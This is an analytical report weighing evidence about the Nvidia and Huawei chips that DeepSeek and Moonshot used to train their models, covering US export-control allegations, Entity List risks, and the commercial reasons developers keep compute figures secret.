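| Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | Total stock, shared with High-Flyer | About 50,000 Hopper chips | About 24,500, if 30,000 were H20s |
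| US officials, June 2025 | Access, perhaps including rented chips | "Large volumes" of H100s | Unknown |

The second row of the table can be true along with the third and fourth, although much of the dispute treated them as incompatible. It would take 20,000 H800s and H100s less than six days to do all the training in the V3 report. A company with that many chips might well use 2,048 of them on one model for two months and the rest for experiments, customers and trading. Patel and colleagues accept that the $6 million may be right for the pre-training run. They object to using it as the cost of the model, which they compare to presenting one line of a product's bill of materials as its full cost. Their own estimate of DeepSeek's spending on servers, about $1.6 billion, is nearly 300 times as much but is consistent with the $6 million figure.

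The sources do disagree about H100s. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's total at about 10,000, the officials alleged large volumes, and Nvidia denied that DeepSeek had used any. None published evidence. Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, but it can't track every resale, and it had an obvious interest in denying that its chips had reached China unlawfully. The officials may have had intelligence they could not release, but they were also defending a policy that DeepSeek's success had made look ineffective.

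Confirming that DeepSeek had access to H100s would not settle whether export controls were violated, because "access" includes renting chips abroad, which was probably lawful at the time. The officials referred to chips "procured" after the controls, which suggests a purchase, but they did not give a seller, date or place.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, did not give a training cost. Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate. They believed that R1 must have needed a great deal of compute, and that publishing the cost would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than it had publicly suggested.

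DeepSeek published the figure that September, in supplementary material to a version of the paper in *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s, in 64 servers of eight. The company first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version, for about 198 hours (101,000 GPU-hours), and then R1 itself for about 80 hours (41,000 GPU-hours). Generating example answers for the model to learn from took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

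That is about a twentieth of the compute used for V3, on a quarter of the chips. If the number is right, Patel and colleagues were wrong about why DeepSeek had withheld it, since it doesn't indicate a large stock of chips. But the table in the paper covers only work on H800s. DeepSeek also used A100s to test its methods on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, and it did not say how long that took.

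Press reports made the $294,000 figure look more remarkable than it was. The Reuters report on CTV News stated that DeepSeek trained R1 for 80 hours in total, a figure that leaves out R1-Zero and accounts for only $82,000 of the $294,000. It also compared the cost with a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. But DeepSeek made R1 by refining V3, so the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains. The two models together took 2.9 million GPU-hours, or about $5.9 million, excluding the research that led up to them.

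Reuters also reported that DeepSeek had acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, but An and colleagues had published a paper about those A100s a year earlier.

### Nvidia's records

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) later obtained some of Nvidia's documents. In a letter to the commerce secretary on 28 January 2026, its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that Nvidia staff had given DeepSeek extensive technical support and helped it train far more efficiently. He quoted an internal Nvidia report: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training".

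The same words appear in the abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and a second phrase in the letter, about the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", also matches the report word for word. The Nvidia employee was almost certainly copying from DeepSeek's paper, so the record is not independent evidence for DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours.

The letter is better evidence about the relationship between the two companies. Nvidia treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner, and DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time. Engineers who help a customer speed up its software usually learn what chips it runs on, so Nvidia's claim about H800s is probably based on more than sales records. But its engineers would have seen only the systems DeepSeek chose to show them.

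Moolenaar's letter gave no number for DeepSeek's chips and cited no Nvidia record of DeepSeek having an H100. The committee had asserted in April 2025 that DeepSeek ran on chips restricted from export to China, so it would have had a strong reason to publish such a record. The absence of one is slight evidence that Nvidia did not know of a large H100 stock, but almost no evidence against smuggling, because smuggled chips would not appear in Nvidia's files under DeepSeek's name. Moolenaar also complained that Nvidia helped DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from H800s, which makes sense only if DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as it had claimed.

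### V4 and the Blackwell allegation

By February 2026, the accusation had shifted from H100s to Blackwell chips. US officials and press reports alleged that DeepSeek was using them but published no technical evidence, according to Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. That November 2026 investigation found numerical patterns in V4's published weights that match Blackwell, which supports the allegation but does not prove that DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwell chips. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has ever denied the allegation directly.

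DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Its V3 report had given the GPU-hours in the abstract, included a cost table in the introduction and opened its infrastructure chapter with a section called "Compute Clusters". The infrastructure chapter of *DeepSeek-V4* has no such section, and DeepSeek does not name the chip it used for pre-training. DeepSeek had once advertised how few chips it needed, but it stopped giving the number at about the time US officials began to accuse it of using Blackwell chips.

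Huawei is the other candidate. DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei said its Ascend 950 systems would support the model. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei did not specify which. Post-training consists largely of having the model generate answers and scoring them. Ascend chips are fairly good at that, but pre-training is much harder to do on them.

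According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and the company still generated most of its answers for customers on Western hardware. Cunningham thinks that DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important training runs. When the Chinese company Meituan trained a model similar in size to DeepSeek's V4 on more than 50,000 domestic chips, it announced this. DeepSeek would have had good reason to do the same if it had pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips, so its silence makes it somewhat more likely that it used Nvidia chips.

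Even if DeepSeek did use Blackwell chips, it may have rented them abroad before the remote-access rule of November 2026. The allegation is therefore not an accusation of illegality unless it includes the chips' location.

### The leaked investor meeting

The most specific account of DeepSeek's total stock of chips comes from a document that DeepSeek has not confirmed. In May 2026, as the company was completing its first round of outside investment, worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), Liang spent about four hours answering investors' questions online. In July, a PDF of the purported transcript began to circulate on the Chinese internet.

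Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported on the meeting's minutes, which the Shanghai business outlet Yicai had seen. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, and most of it had arrived in the previous two months. Liang reportedly put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies and blamed the whole gap on compute. He said DeepSeek was getting comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power.

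If most of the 20,000 had only just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-series equivalents in early 2026, when it must have been finishing V4. That would have been enough. By the estimates in the previous section, pre-training V4-Pro would take about 6.7 million GPU-hours on H100s, and the smaller V4-Flash about 1.7 million more. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could do both in ten weeks. DeepSeek's own papers describe 2,048 H800s and 10,000 A100s. The A100s count as about 3,000 H100s, so the total is also roughly 5,000.

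The minutes are much harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had 20,000 H800s and H100s, not counting any H20s. Both accounts can be right only if more than half of that computing power had gone elsewhere by early 2026. High-Flyer shared the chips and may have kept many of them, or Liang may have counted only those that DeepSeek owned. If the minutes are genuine and Liang was candid, the simplest explanation is that SemiAnalysis's estimate was too high.

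DeepSeek's founder had reasons to understate how many chips he had. He was asking for money to buy more, and if he had a large stock of smuggled chips, admitting it in front of dozens of strangers would have been reckless. But misleading investors about a company's main physical asset is risky, and some of these investors, such as Tencent, know a lot about chips.

The minutes also do not show what kind of chips arrived that spring, because they give the amount as "equivalent to" a number of H-series GPUs. About 8,700 B200s have the same arithmetic speed as 20,000 H100s, so a delivery of Blackwell chips would be consistent with the minutes. H20s, Huawei chips or a mixture would be too.

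According to the transcript, Liang also reportedly told the investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. It is not clear whether these accelerators are part of the 20,000. Cunningham tested the four-to-one ratio and found it reasonable for running finished models. For large-scale training, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 is equivalent to eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips. By that measure, 16,000 Ascends would be equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

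Cunningham also estimates that such a fleet of 16,000 chips would fill about 42 of Huawei's 384-chip systems and draw some 23 megawatts. If the chips mostly ran V4-Flash, they could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. He puts demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion a day, not counting its free chat service. The Huawei chips could therefore plausibly serve those customers and do much of the post-training, which would free the Nvidia chips for pre-training. This division fits Bloomberg's account of the Chinese coverage, in which Liang reportedly talked about a reliance on Nvidia for AI development.

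Liang reportedly said that the largest AI models now have about 800 billion active parameters and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all $7.4 billion of its new funding on compute. The claim about cost looks wrong at first. Training such a model on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 110 million GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, this would cost about $220 million, or about 3% of the new funding.

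But DeepSeek mostly uses chips it owns, and to finish in 90 days it would need about 51,000 H100s or H200s. At the October 2026 mainland price of more than 6 million yuan for eight H200s, they would cost about $5.7 billion. Prices were probably lower in May, but preliminary experiments would add to the cost, so the remark is believable for a company that has to buy its chips in China. The same training run can cost $220 million if one counts rented hours, or most of $7 billion if one counts the purchase of a cluster. Readers had faced the same ambiguity in the V3 report's $5.6 million figure.

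Nobody has authenticated the transcript. Zhang noted that neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the minutes. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter by the consultancy Momentum Works, translated only selected answers and left out the figures for DeepSeek's chips. It described the transcript as "more sensitive in some areas" and warned that the speaker had not confirmed the recording behind it.

DeepSeek's response suggests that at least some of the transcript was genuine. On 25 July Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had told prospective backers of a second funding round that it was suspending the deal. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who attributed the decision partly to Liang's frustration over online reports of what he had told investors. A forgery could have frustrated him too, but a company would normally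 just say that the transcript was fake. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions about it.

The second funding round was to bring in at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of 480 billion yuan or more. DeepSeek gave notice of the suspension orally and left open whether it would resume the talks. It had also begun to prepare for a stock-market listing, and Bloomberg's sources thought it might file before the end of 2026. A prospectus would normally have to describe the company's main assets and legal risks, both of which include its chips.

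## The case that fear of sanctions keeps developers silent

A Chinese developer that publishes the type, source and location of its chips may be giving US investigators evidence. Suppose a developer wrote that it had trained a model on 4,000 B300s at a partner's data centre in Inner Mongolia. BIS reviews applications to send Blackwell chips such as the B300 to China with a presumption of denial, so somebody would very likely have broken US law. At eight chips per server, investigators would be looking for about 500 servers. They could ask Nvidia and the server makers who had bought that many, and they would know which data centre to investigate.

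DeepSeek risked much less when it named 2,048 H800s in its V3 report, because Chinese companies could buy H800s freely until October 2023. Moonshot could also have bought the H800s it used for Kimi K2 legally before then. A developer that feared sanctions would disclose chips like these and stop disclosing once it had better ones, which fits DeepSeek's silence about the chips it used for V4.

Even the number of GPU-hours can reveal what kind of chip a developer used. Outsiders can estimate from V4-Pro's published parameter and token counts that training it took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If DeepSeek had reported 3 million GPU-hours, each chip would have averaged 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than two and a half times the rate DeepSeek got from H800s for V3. Readers would have suspected a better chip. Fear of sanctions could therefore explain why DeepSeek stopped publishing GPU-hours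 as well as the name of the chip.

In February 2026 a senior US official said the government believed DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the Blackwell chips were in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew. The claim about concealment is a prediction by an unnamed official with an interest in the dispute, so it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek did.

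### Who is liable, and under whose law

US export law covers both the seller who ships a chip to China and anyone who re-exports it from a third country. A clause called General Prohibition Ten also covers anyone who knowingly buys, uses, stores, finances or services illegally exported goods. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. A developer that trains on smuggled chips is therefore liable if it knew they were smuggled, and its own technical report could help prove that it knew.

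The United States can't easily arrest an engineer who stays in Beijing. It has a better chance of arresting a broker in Singapore or a server salesman in California, so a developer that is open about its chips may endanger its suppliers more than its own staff. A developer that exposed one supplier would also have trouble finding another.

China does not enforce US export controls, and reselling a chip inside the country is not illegal merely because US rules barred its export. The person who brought it in may have evaded Chinese customs, which would be a separate offence. This helps explain why the domestic market can be fairly open. In 2025, US officials identified dozens of Chinese companies that had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, according to a Reuters report carried in Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). BIS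 had not put them on the Entity List by June 2026.

### What a developer could lose

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without proving that it did anything illegal. In November 2026 it listed Megaspeed and related firms. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China. The rule cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. A developer's own description of its chips could easily meet this "significant risk" standard.

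A company on the US Entity List needs a licence for everything that US export rules cover, and BIS will presumably refuse. A listed developer would lose its lawful supply of chips as well as any unlawful one. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, have US approval to buy H200s and would probably lose it if they were listed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has listed AI developers before. In January 2025 it added ten organisations for helping to modernise China's armed forces through advanced AI research, according to its *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). Zhipu AI was among them. BIS has also listed suppliers inside China, including four companies it accused of seeking AI chips for the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US blacklists 4 Chinese firms for helping military get AI chips*.

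A listing can also cause trouble for a company's subsidiaries and business partners. After BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023, executives at Nvidia and AMD faced questions about their dealings with it, and BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries two years later (Free Malaysia Today, *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units*, 2025). *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, almost a year and a half before Megaspeed was listed. A supplier may therefore cut off a customer as soon as officials start asking about it.

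Intermediaries also risk prison. The Justice Department took over the Megaspeed case from the Commerce Department for a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The firms that BIS listed along with Megaspeed included a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, so even the largest Chinese cloud companies cannot assume BIS will leave their foreign operations alone.

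Rented computing power abroad may be the most valuable thing a developer could lose. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre in November 2026, after BIS announced its rule on remote access. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, $150 million would buy 37.5 million hours, equivalent to about 86 million hours on H100s. That is nearly six times the higher of the two estimates for pre-training Kimi K3. Moonshot lost the deal because the law changed, not because it had disclosed anything, but the case shows how much a developer may depend on a single foreign host. A host that feared being listed itself would have strong reason to drop a customer who talked about its chips.

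The threat to investors and customers is less certain. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company but does not stop them from using its models or buying its shares. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, went public after BIS added it to the Entity List, and its shares were trading in Hong Kong in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Treasury sanctions would be much worse, because they can freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it at all. The US government could also ban Chinese models, which people in Silicon Valley were debating that month, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Investors can worry about such penalties before any are imposed, and DeepSeek will need investors because it is preparing a stock-market listing.

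### The allegations about Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026 and said it was the largest open-weight model yet published. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on X of having "acquired" servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and of having "accessed" GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation.

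Kratsios published no evidence about the chips. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters report, quotes him saying only "we have information" about the distillation. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that he gave no evidence for that claim either. The government may have had intelligence it wanted to protect, but outsiders could not check the accusation.

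The difference between "acquired" and "accessed" matters legally because Moonshot needed a US licence to buy GB300s anywhere, while renting them in Thailand was probably still lawful in July 2026. Kratsios did not say where the acquired servers were, who sold them or when. His word "likely" also leaves open whether Moonshot used the chips for K3 or for something else.

Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House*, summarises the Nvidia chief executive's view of the wider dispute as a call to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. This policy argument does not settle whether Moonshot had GB300s.

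Beijing replied mainly about distillation. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and said that China respected intellectual property. Five days later, China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the distillation claims as lacking "any actual evidence", threatened countermeasures and noted that nearly 200 US start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry did not mention chips, but neither did the question it was answering, so it would be wrong to read much into the omission.

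Press reports have since added two more accounts of Moonshot's hardware:

| Chips | Where | Basis for the claim | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 servers, number not given | Thailand for some, not stated for the rest | Kratsios's post | None from Moonshot |
| 20,000 Nvidia chips, H200s according to sources | Alibaba's cloud | Bloomberg report with unnamed sources | Alibaba disputes the type of chip but not the deal |
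| 32 B300 servers | China | Documents that Bloomberg reported on | Moonshot disputes the documents |

The Alibaba report, which The Next Web summarised, says that Moonshot trained K3 on the 20,000 chips. If they were H200s running at 40 per cent of maximum speed, they could have finished pre-training in two to four weeks, so K3 did not require Blackwell chips. But The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reported that Moonshot would need more advanced Nvidia chips for K4, which it planned to make significantly larger.

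The 32 servers are a much smaller matter. Stan (2026) described them in November in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. At eight chips each, they would hold 256 B300s, equivalent to about 590 H100s. Pre-training K3 on them would have taken at least 15 months, though they could have been useful for experiments or for serving customers. They are also more incriminating than a larger cluster in Thailand, because somebody must have brought them into China, almost certainly without a US licence.

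In July, BIS opened a formal investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies were getting advanced US chips. An administration official told The Information that talks about listing Moonshot were preliminary, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that he was considering both a blacklisting and sanctions. In early November, Moonshot was trying to rent Nvidia chips from European cloud companies, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). The remote-access rule then made such deals much harder. As of 5 December, there is no sign that BIS has listed Moonshot.

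If all of Moonshot's chips were lawful, it could have answered Kratsios by naming them and saying where they were. Its silence fits the theory that it feared what an answer would reveal. But Moonshot did not respond on distillation either, and lawyers often tell companies under investigation to say nothing, even if they have done nothing wrong.

### DeepSeek's delayed Entity Listing

A US government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department did not publish the decision. It was revealed in June 2026 by a Reuters report carried in Malay Mail, which cited two people familiar with the matter. Listings were also pending for more than 100 other companies that the US considered security risks, including the memory chipmaker CXMT. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade. Jeffrey Kessler,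 the official in charge of export controls, was reportedly avoiding adding Chinese companies to the list so as not to increase tension with Beijing.

DeepSeek therefore has a specific reason to be careful. If the committee's approval still stands, the Commerce Department could publish the listing whenever relations with China get worse or Congress demands action. If DeepSeek admitted that it had Blackwell chips in China, the delay would be much harder to defend.

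The same report also weakens the case for silence. In 2025, a State Department official accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of trying to get chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek had admitted to none of this, but the committee still approved the listing, so secrecy did not protect the company from the decision. Diplomacy has protected it so far. The seven Megaspeed group companies that BIS listed in November all had addresses in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, which suggests that BIS was still reluctant to list companies in China itself.

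Chinese developers may not find this restraint very reassuring, because they can't predict how long it will last and a technical report stays online permanently.

### The risk from Beijing

A developer that got round Beijing's import limits has reason to fear the Chinese government as well as the US government. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, describes the alleged purchases as a way around both US export controls and Chinese import controls. The risks depend on the chip and its location. Using B300s in a mainland data centre could get a developer into trouble with both governments, whereas GB300s in Thailand never enter China and so do not need Beijing's import permission.

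The 20,000 chips that Alibaba reportedly supplied to Moonshot show how this might affect what a company says. The United States had approved Alibaba to buy H200s, but Beijing did not allow imports until the summer of 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. If Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 H200s, most were probably either outside the mainland or imported without Beijing's approval. Alibaba would have had a good reason to dispute the type of chip even if Washington had licensed every one. Or it may have disputed the report because the chips were of another type, such as H20s or H800s.

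The penalty is hard to estimate because Beijing has published neither its limits nor a scale of punishments. A developer might face a customs case, lose its chance of an import quota or lose a state-funded data centre as a customer. Companies that depend on officials' goodwill to get more chips have reason to keep quiet about those they already have, even without a formal threat.

### Lawful chips that nobody discloses

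Developers often keep quiet about chips they obtained lawfully. OpenAI and Anthropic can buy any Nvidia chip, yet they seldom name the chips behind their leading models. Many of the developers whose training chips Ríos and colleagues could not identify also had nothing to fear from export controls. These developers must have some other motive for staying silent, and Chinese developers could easily share it.

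Fear of sanctions could also explain why a company with something to hide keeps quiet about its lawful chips. If a developer named its chips only when they were H800s or H20s, people could take its silence about other chips as a sign that they were prohibited. A policy of never answering avoids this. Lawful chips can also become a problem later, as developers who rented abroad learned in 2025, when BIS made contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

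This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because fear can then explain silence about any chip. Changes in what one company discloses are more informative. DeepSeek published chip types, numbers and GPU-hours when its known chips were A100s and H800s, but withheld all three for V4. An ordinary preference for secrecy does not by itself explain the timing of that change, though DeepSeek also became a much larger business in between.

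### Whether openness pays

Silence can make a company look guilty, but DeepSeek's experience suggests that publishing details of lawful chips is not a very effective way for a company to clear its name. DeepSeek published figures for V3 that supported its claim to unusual efficiency, but within weeks Alexandr Wang alleged that it had a hidden stock of H100s. A year later, the chairman of the House Select Committee complained even about the lawful H800s that DeepSeek had named, so disclosure had given its critics more material without settling the dispute.

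Companies that name Chinese chips seem to have done better. Neither Meituan nor Zhipu is known to have lost anything by naming them, even though BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips might itself breach US rules. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, so it had less to lose than most.

There is no clear public case of a Chinese developer being penalized for naming its chips. That is only weak evidence that disclosure is safe, since the developers with the most to lose would be the least likely to disclose.

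Private cooperation with BIS has a better record. KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the agency removed one organisation in China and six aliases of another from the list, after a review and commitments to improve export compliance. A company can make such commitments to BIS without publishing anything about its chips.

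## The case that the silence is ordinary commercial secrecy

A developer's computing power largely determines how big a model it can train and how soon, and how cheaply it can serve customers. Competitors in any country would like to know these things, and companies seldom volunteer them. Chinese developers may therefore be hiding their chip counts for the same reasons as American ones, regardless of US export rules.

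### What others can infer from a chip count

A rival can use a chip count to predict the size and date of a developer's next model. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that these were Grace Blackwell chips. Plans already existed to bring 400,000 GPUs online, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026).

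*GPT-6*, a web page that collects estimates about the model, puts the start of training around January 2026 and the end of pre-training around July. If each chip is equivalent to 2.3 H100s and runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, 100,000 of them could do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in six months, nearly 150 times as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. With 400,000 chips, OpenAI could do four times as much in the same period. Astra came out about eight months after training began, so a rival that knew when the new chips would start work could guess when the next model would come out.

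A low chip count can be just as useful to a rival. If DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 H100s in May 2026, as the leaked minutes of its investor meeting indicate, it would need about 230 days to pre-train a model with 800 billion active parameters. Competitors could rule out such a model for most of a year, unless DeepSeek got more chips.

Customers and competitors can also use a chip count to work out what a developer spends to answer a query. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips to serve a trillion tokens a day, and each chip costs $2 an hour to run. The developer spends $480,000 a day, or 48 cents per million tokens. If it charges 60 cents, a rival knows that the developer can cut its price by only a fifth before losing money. If the developer needs only 5,000 chips for the same work, its cost is 24 cents and it can cut the price by 60 per cent. A large customer could use the same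 calculation to decide how big a discount to ask for.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for DeepSeek. It charges much less for V4 than American companies charge for comparable models, but Ríos and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the reason was cheap chips, control of the whole system or subsidised capacity. Patel and colleagues thought in January 2025 that DeepSeek was serving its models at cost to gain market share. A competitor would respond differently to an efficient rival than to one that is forgoing profit.

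Suppliers can bargain harder if they know how many chips a developer has. If a developer had 5,000 chips and had promised its customers a service that needs 8,000, the missing 3,000 would cost 2.25 billion yuan at the October 2026 mainland price of about 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s. A broker who knew about the shortage and the deadline could hold out for 10 per cent more, adding 225 million yuan (about $33 million). This risk is greatest when chips are scarce, as they are in China. Secrecy gives less protection against Nvidia, which knows what it has sold and often helps customers to set up their systems.

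Even estimates of such figures are sold. *GPT-6* reserves its estimates of Astra's parameter count, training data and total training time for "Institutional clients", and SemiAnalysis sells a detailed model of who owns which chips. The buyers may more often be investors than rival developers, but a company still has reason not to give away information that others will pay for.

### American practice since 2020

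American developers used to publish much more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the number of training tokens, the type of chip and the total compute. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to describe the hardware or the training compute, citing the "competitive landscape" and safety. This is unusually direct evidence that a company that could buy any chip it wanted kept these details secret partly for commercial reasons.

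Google became less open at about the same time. In 2022 it reported training its PaLM model on 6,144 of its own AI chips, called TPUs. HackerNoon's *Gemini A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models Training Infrastructure* reproduces a passage from Google's first Gemini report. The passage describes how Google joined large groups of TPUs, or "SuperPods", in several data centres to train Gemini Ultra, but does not give the number of SuperPods.

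| Model | Type of chip | Number of chips | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Nvidia V100 | Not stated | 3.1 × 10²³ operations |
| PaLM, 2022 | Google TPU v4 | 6,144 | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, from parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Nvidia Grace Blackwell, according to Huang | More than 100,000 | Can't be calculated from the published figures |

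OpenAI announced Astra's chip count to the press, but the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, does not mention chips or compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest range on the European Union's form. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 33 trillion tokens, would fall in the same range. Outsiders also lack Astra's parameter count, so they can't use the standard formula to estimate its training compute.

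Anthropic discloses less. The training section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the web crawler used to collect data but not the chips used for training. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article about the preceding models, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

In 2026 Google Cloud described AI Hypercomputer, a collection of hardware, as the foundation of the Gemini models. It includes two new kinds of TPU and machines with Nvidia chips, so readers cannot tell from the description which chips trained a particular Gemini model, or how many.

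*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best comparison across companies, scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. Nine of these concern compute, including the hardware, duration and energy use of the final training run and who provided the computing power. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed all nine. DeepSeek came third, disclosing four for its R1 model. Google and Alibaba each disclosed only the name of the compute provider, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed none of the nine.

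By this measure, a Chinese developer was more open about compute than any leading American developer. But the comparison predates V4, which would probably score lower than R1 because DeepSeek disclosed much less about its hardware.

The index shows that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, like DeepSeek, became less open. In 2024 AI21 disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but by 2025 it no longer disclosed its training compute. Because AI21 had no sanctions to fear, its case, like OpenAI's, suggests that a developer may simply become more secretive as its business grows. The average score across all 100 items also fell, from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this is weaker evidence because Wan and colleagues had replaced most of the items and made some stricter.

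Wan and colleagues suggest that heavy spending on infrastructure may lead companies to see compute as a "core competitive differentiator". They also found the least disclosure for the models that probably took the most compute to train. Commercial secrecy would explain this pattern, because figures for the most advanced models are the most useful to rivals. IBM disclosed everything about a model with only 8 billion parameters, which was not a competitive concern for leading developers.

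### Why publish one number and hide the rest?

DeepSeek published a cost of $5.6 million for V3's final training run, which brought it worldwide attention, but did not say how many chips it had in total. A company that wanted only to protect its secrets would have published no compute figures at all. The two decisions make sense together as publicity, because the story of a small team training a strong model for $5.6 million would be less remarkable if readers also knew that the team could draw on tens of thousands of chips for earlier experiments.

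IBM's accounts show how much a figure for the final run can leave out. The company told Wan and colleagues that its Granite model cost about $10 million:

- data processing: $4 million
- searches for the best training settings: $2 million
- the final pre-training run: $2 million
- post-training and related experiments: $2 million

IBM could truthfully have advertised a $2 million training run, although that was only a fifth of the model's total cost. Writer reported a very different split, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. If the final run was between 20 and 80 per cent of V3's total cost, as these two cases suggest, the total was between $7 million and $28 million. That range excludes the purchase of a cluster, and it is only a rough guide because DeepSeek was developing a much larger model with several new techniques.

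DeepSeek seems to have used a different number to attract researchers, who want to work where chips are plentiful. According to Patel and colleagues, it boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no limits on use. These need not have been smuggled chips, since DeepSeek and High-Flyer already had 10,000 A100s and could have bought H800s lawfully. Patel and colleagues also noticed that DeepSeek's report on R1 left out benchmarks on which the model did not lead. Such selective reporting is common in the industry and has nothing to do with export controls.

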